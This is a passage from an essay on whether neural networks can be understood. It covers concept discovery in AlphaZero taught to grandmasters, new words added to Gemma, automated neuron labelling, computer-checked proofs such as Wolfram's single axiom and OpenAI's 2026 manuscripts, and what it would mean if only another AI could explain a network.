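The best test so far used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became far stronger than any human player by learning chess entirely from games against itself. Still, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many patterns in its activations that corresponded to human chess concepts. But a network may also have concepts that people lack. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied another network that plays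 at grandmaster level. The researchers could read human concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50–65%. The deeper layers may represent unfamiliar concepts, or familiar ones in a form that the researchers' method misses.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people didn't, then tried to teach them to people. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations of the game. For each candidate concept, the researchers compared the continuation it preferred with inferior ones and solved

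$$\min \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}^{+}_t \ge \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}^{-}_t \ \text{ for every } t$$

Here $\mathbf{z}^{+}_t$ is the list of activations $t$ moves into the preferred continuation, and $\mathbf{z}^{-}_t$ is the list for an inferior one. The solution $\mathbf{v}$ is a pattern that is at least as strong at every step of the preferred continuation as at the same step of the inferior one, so it may represent the idea behind the plan. Minimising $\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert_1$, the sum of the sizes of its entries, keeps the pattern simple.

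Most of the resulting patterns were useless for teaching, because they represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To find teachable ones, the researchers used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. They kept a concept only if the student disagreed with the finished program about the best move in more than 80% of the concept's example positions, and then improved on new examples after training on others. Filtering for teachability removed 97.6% of the concepts. The researchers then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human games could reconstruct them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games. Together, the two filters left fewer than 2% of the concepts.

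Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They first tried four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
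|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did the same on three and did worse on two. On average they solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give this average a standard error of 0.12, but the gains and losses they report imply at least 0.3 if each concept is treated as one observation. The improvement is therefore less certain than they suggest, though it is still unlikely to be due to chance alone.

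The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept and acknowledge that the new puzzles may have been easier or that the players may have just learned to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero games could have tested the second possibility. The researchers did make such a comparison with their artificial student, which learned more from examples of a concept than from random positions. They also kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples, so the results provide little evidence about whether people could learn the concepts the researchers discarded.

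In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it somewhere else, to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The weakness made it possible to give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a long-term advantage. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying the solutions and two of the four afterwards. But Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't immediately clear what the concept's examples have in common, and their own description of it is tentative.

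So the grandmasters may have learned a skill without learning an explanation of it, much as Polanyi's skilled performers do. The study is evidence that people can learn to use some machine concepts, but weaker evidence that anyone understands them, because nobody stated a concept and then correctly predicted AlphaZero's moves from that statement.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, think that understanding machines will require new words. A chess player who had no word for "fork", a move that attacks two pieces at once, would need a sentence every time the idea came up and would find it difficult to build further ideas on it. They also argue that researchers who call a pattern of activations "sentiment" tend to assume it matches the human idea, and that an unfamiliar name would remind them that it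 may not. They accept that any concept may have a long description in ordinary language. Their argument is about convenience as well as comprehension, and it doesn't require that any concept be impossible for people to understand.

The researchers tested the idea by adding words to Gemma, one of Google's language models. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, so they added one new list and trained only that list. The new word meant "good" as measured by Gemma's own scores. They had Gemma write several answers to each question and score them, then trained the word so that asking for a "good" answer made high-scoring answers more likely. Gemma scored its own answers 3.8 out of 5 on average when asked for extremely "good" answers, and 3.2 when asked for answers that were extremely *not* "good".

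The researchers learned something from the word. A "good" tiramisu recipe was effusive, and a request for a bad one produced a refusal, the kind of answer Gemma often scores lowest. But people can use such a word without knowing what it means.

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes a new word that makes a Gemma model answer in a single sentence. When the researchers asked the model for synonyms, one of its suggestions was "lack". They call this a *machine-only synonym*, a word that has the same kind of effect on the model but strikes people as unrelated. Anyone can memorise that "lack" produces short answers, but that does not explain why it does, even though "lack" is an ordinary English word.

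### Labels written by machines

People could also ask AI systems to write the explanations. In automated interpretability, a language model reads passages that activate a neuron or feature and writes a short label for it. Another model then uses only the label to predict how strongly it will respond to each word of new text. The closer the predictions are to the real activations, the higher the label's score.

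Early labels were poor. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of a version of GPT-2. Just over 1,000 labels, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Labels for features from sparse autoencoders have since scored much better than labels for neurons, although the scores depend on the test.

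A high score can also be misleading, because a label can accurately predict when a feature is active without revealing anything the model has learned. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that features from models with random weights received scores similar to those of features from trained models.

Even if every feature in a model had a perfect label, people would have too much to read. The replacement model that Lindsey and colleagues built for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. Reading a ten-word label for each would take about seven years of eight-hour days, and the labels would not show how the features work together. An AI could search the labels and answer questions about them, but its users would be relying on it to select the relevant ones.

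### Knowing that a proof is right

In mathematics, people can rely on a machine's work without trusting the machine. A proof in a formal language such as Lean consists of small steps that a simple program can check one by one. People need to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, but they don't have to follow the proof.

Stephen Wolfram has a striking example. Let $p \cdot q$ mean "not both $p$ and $q$". In 2000 he found that a single equation is enough to derive all of the basic logic of "and", "or" and "not":

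$$((p\cdot q)\cdot r)\cdot(p\cdot((p\cdot r)\cdot p)) = r$$

The equation is easy to verify. If $p$ is false, the part before the middle dot is the opposite of $r$ and the part after it is true, so the whole has the same value as $r$. If $p$ is true, the part after the middle dot is the opposite of $r$. When $r$ is true, that part is false, so the whole is true. When $r$ is false, both parts are true, so the whole is false.

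It is much harder to see why every other law follows from this one. In *Logic, Explainability and the Future of Understanding*, Wolfram writes that he knew the result was correct because he "had a computer prove it". He printed the proof in tiny 4-point type. A quarter of a century after the discovery, he was still asking who could understand it, in *Who Can Understand the Proof?* (2025). A reader can check every step of the proof without seeing why the steps lead to the result.

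Philosophers of mathematics have long distinguished understanding a theorem from knowing that it is true. In *Mathematical Understanding*, Avigad (2026) writes that people ultimately look to mathematics for understanding as well as true statements. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have value as a source of knowledge. For example, a flawed proof can introduce an idea that others repair and use, while a flawless one may teach its readers only that the theorem is true.

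AI systems now produce proofs faster than people can study them. In August 2026 OpenAI released proofs of ten results. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, its Astra model generated the mathematical arguments, and people helped to prepare the manuscripts and the formal proofs. Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean code contained no "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step.

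On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, written by an unreleased model that it had given about 4,000 problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that they include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in computer science. Some of the manuscripts have been checked much more thoroughly than others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have been formalised in Lean. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others.

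As of 7 October 2026, the manuscripts have been public for one day, and experts usually take months or years to review a major result. Mathematicians have had no time to make sense of them, so it would be wrong to count them as proofs beyond human understanding. They are written as research papers, unlike Wolfram's list of steps, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that a person edited one of the most important for readability. OpenAI also plans to fund workshops on understanding major AI-produced results, which suggests that it doesn't consider a verified proof enough.

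Mathematicians could understand every one of these proofs without knowing which features and circuits in the network produced them, because a proof explains why a theorem is true, not how the network came up with the proof. Researchers can also prove a guarantee about a network itself and let a computer check the proof, as Gross and colleagues did for small transformers. If an AI wrote such a proof for a large network, people could know that the guarantee held without understanding why.

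### When only another AI understands

An AI might understand another network completely, yet no person could follow its explanation. Whether the network is inscrutable would then depend on whose understanding matters.

Someone could reasonably call a network inscrutable if only another AI could understand the explanation of how it works. People ask for explanations because they have to decide whether to rely on a machine, and an explanation they can't follow doesn't help them judge the machine's reasons. They would have to trust the AI that claims to understand the network, and that AI may be just as opaque. A third AI could check the second, but then people would have to trust the third. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a fluent but wrong account of how it added two numbers, so an AI's confidence in its own explanation is not enough reason to trust it.

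It is also reasonable to say that an AI isn't inscrutable just because people can't understand its explanation. Most people can't follow the proofs of modern number theory, but nobody calls those theorems inexplicable, because specialists understand them. If an AI's explanation is faithful and complete, the obstacle is the limits of human minds, not the network. The comparison is imperfect because a student can train to become a number theorist, whereas a mind that is closed in McGinn's sense could never learn what it was missing. Deutsch would deny this difference and expect people to understand the explanation eventually.

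Both answers can be right, since the network could be inscrutable to people but not to every mind. That would contradict the suggestion that part of intelligence is beyond rational explanation, but Knight's practical worry would remain, because people would still have to rely on a judgement they couldn't follow.

People could test the AI's claim to understand the other network by asking it for surprising predictions about that network, like the one Gao and colleagues made about very long lists. They could check these predictions by experiment even if they couldn't follow the reasoning behind them. A long record of success would be good evidence that the AI had found a real explanation, but it would not help people understand that explanation.
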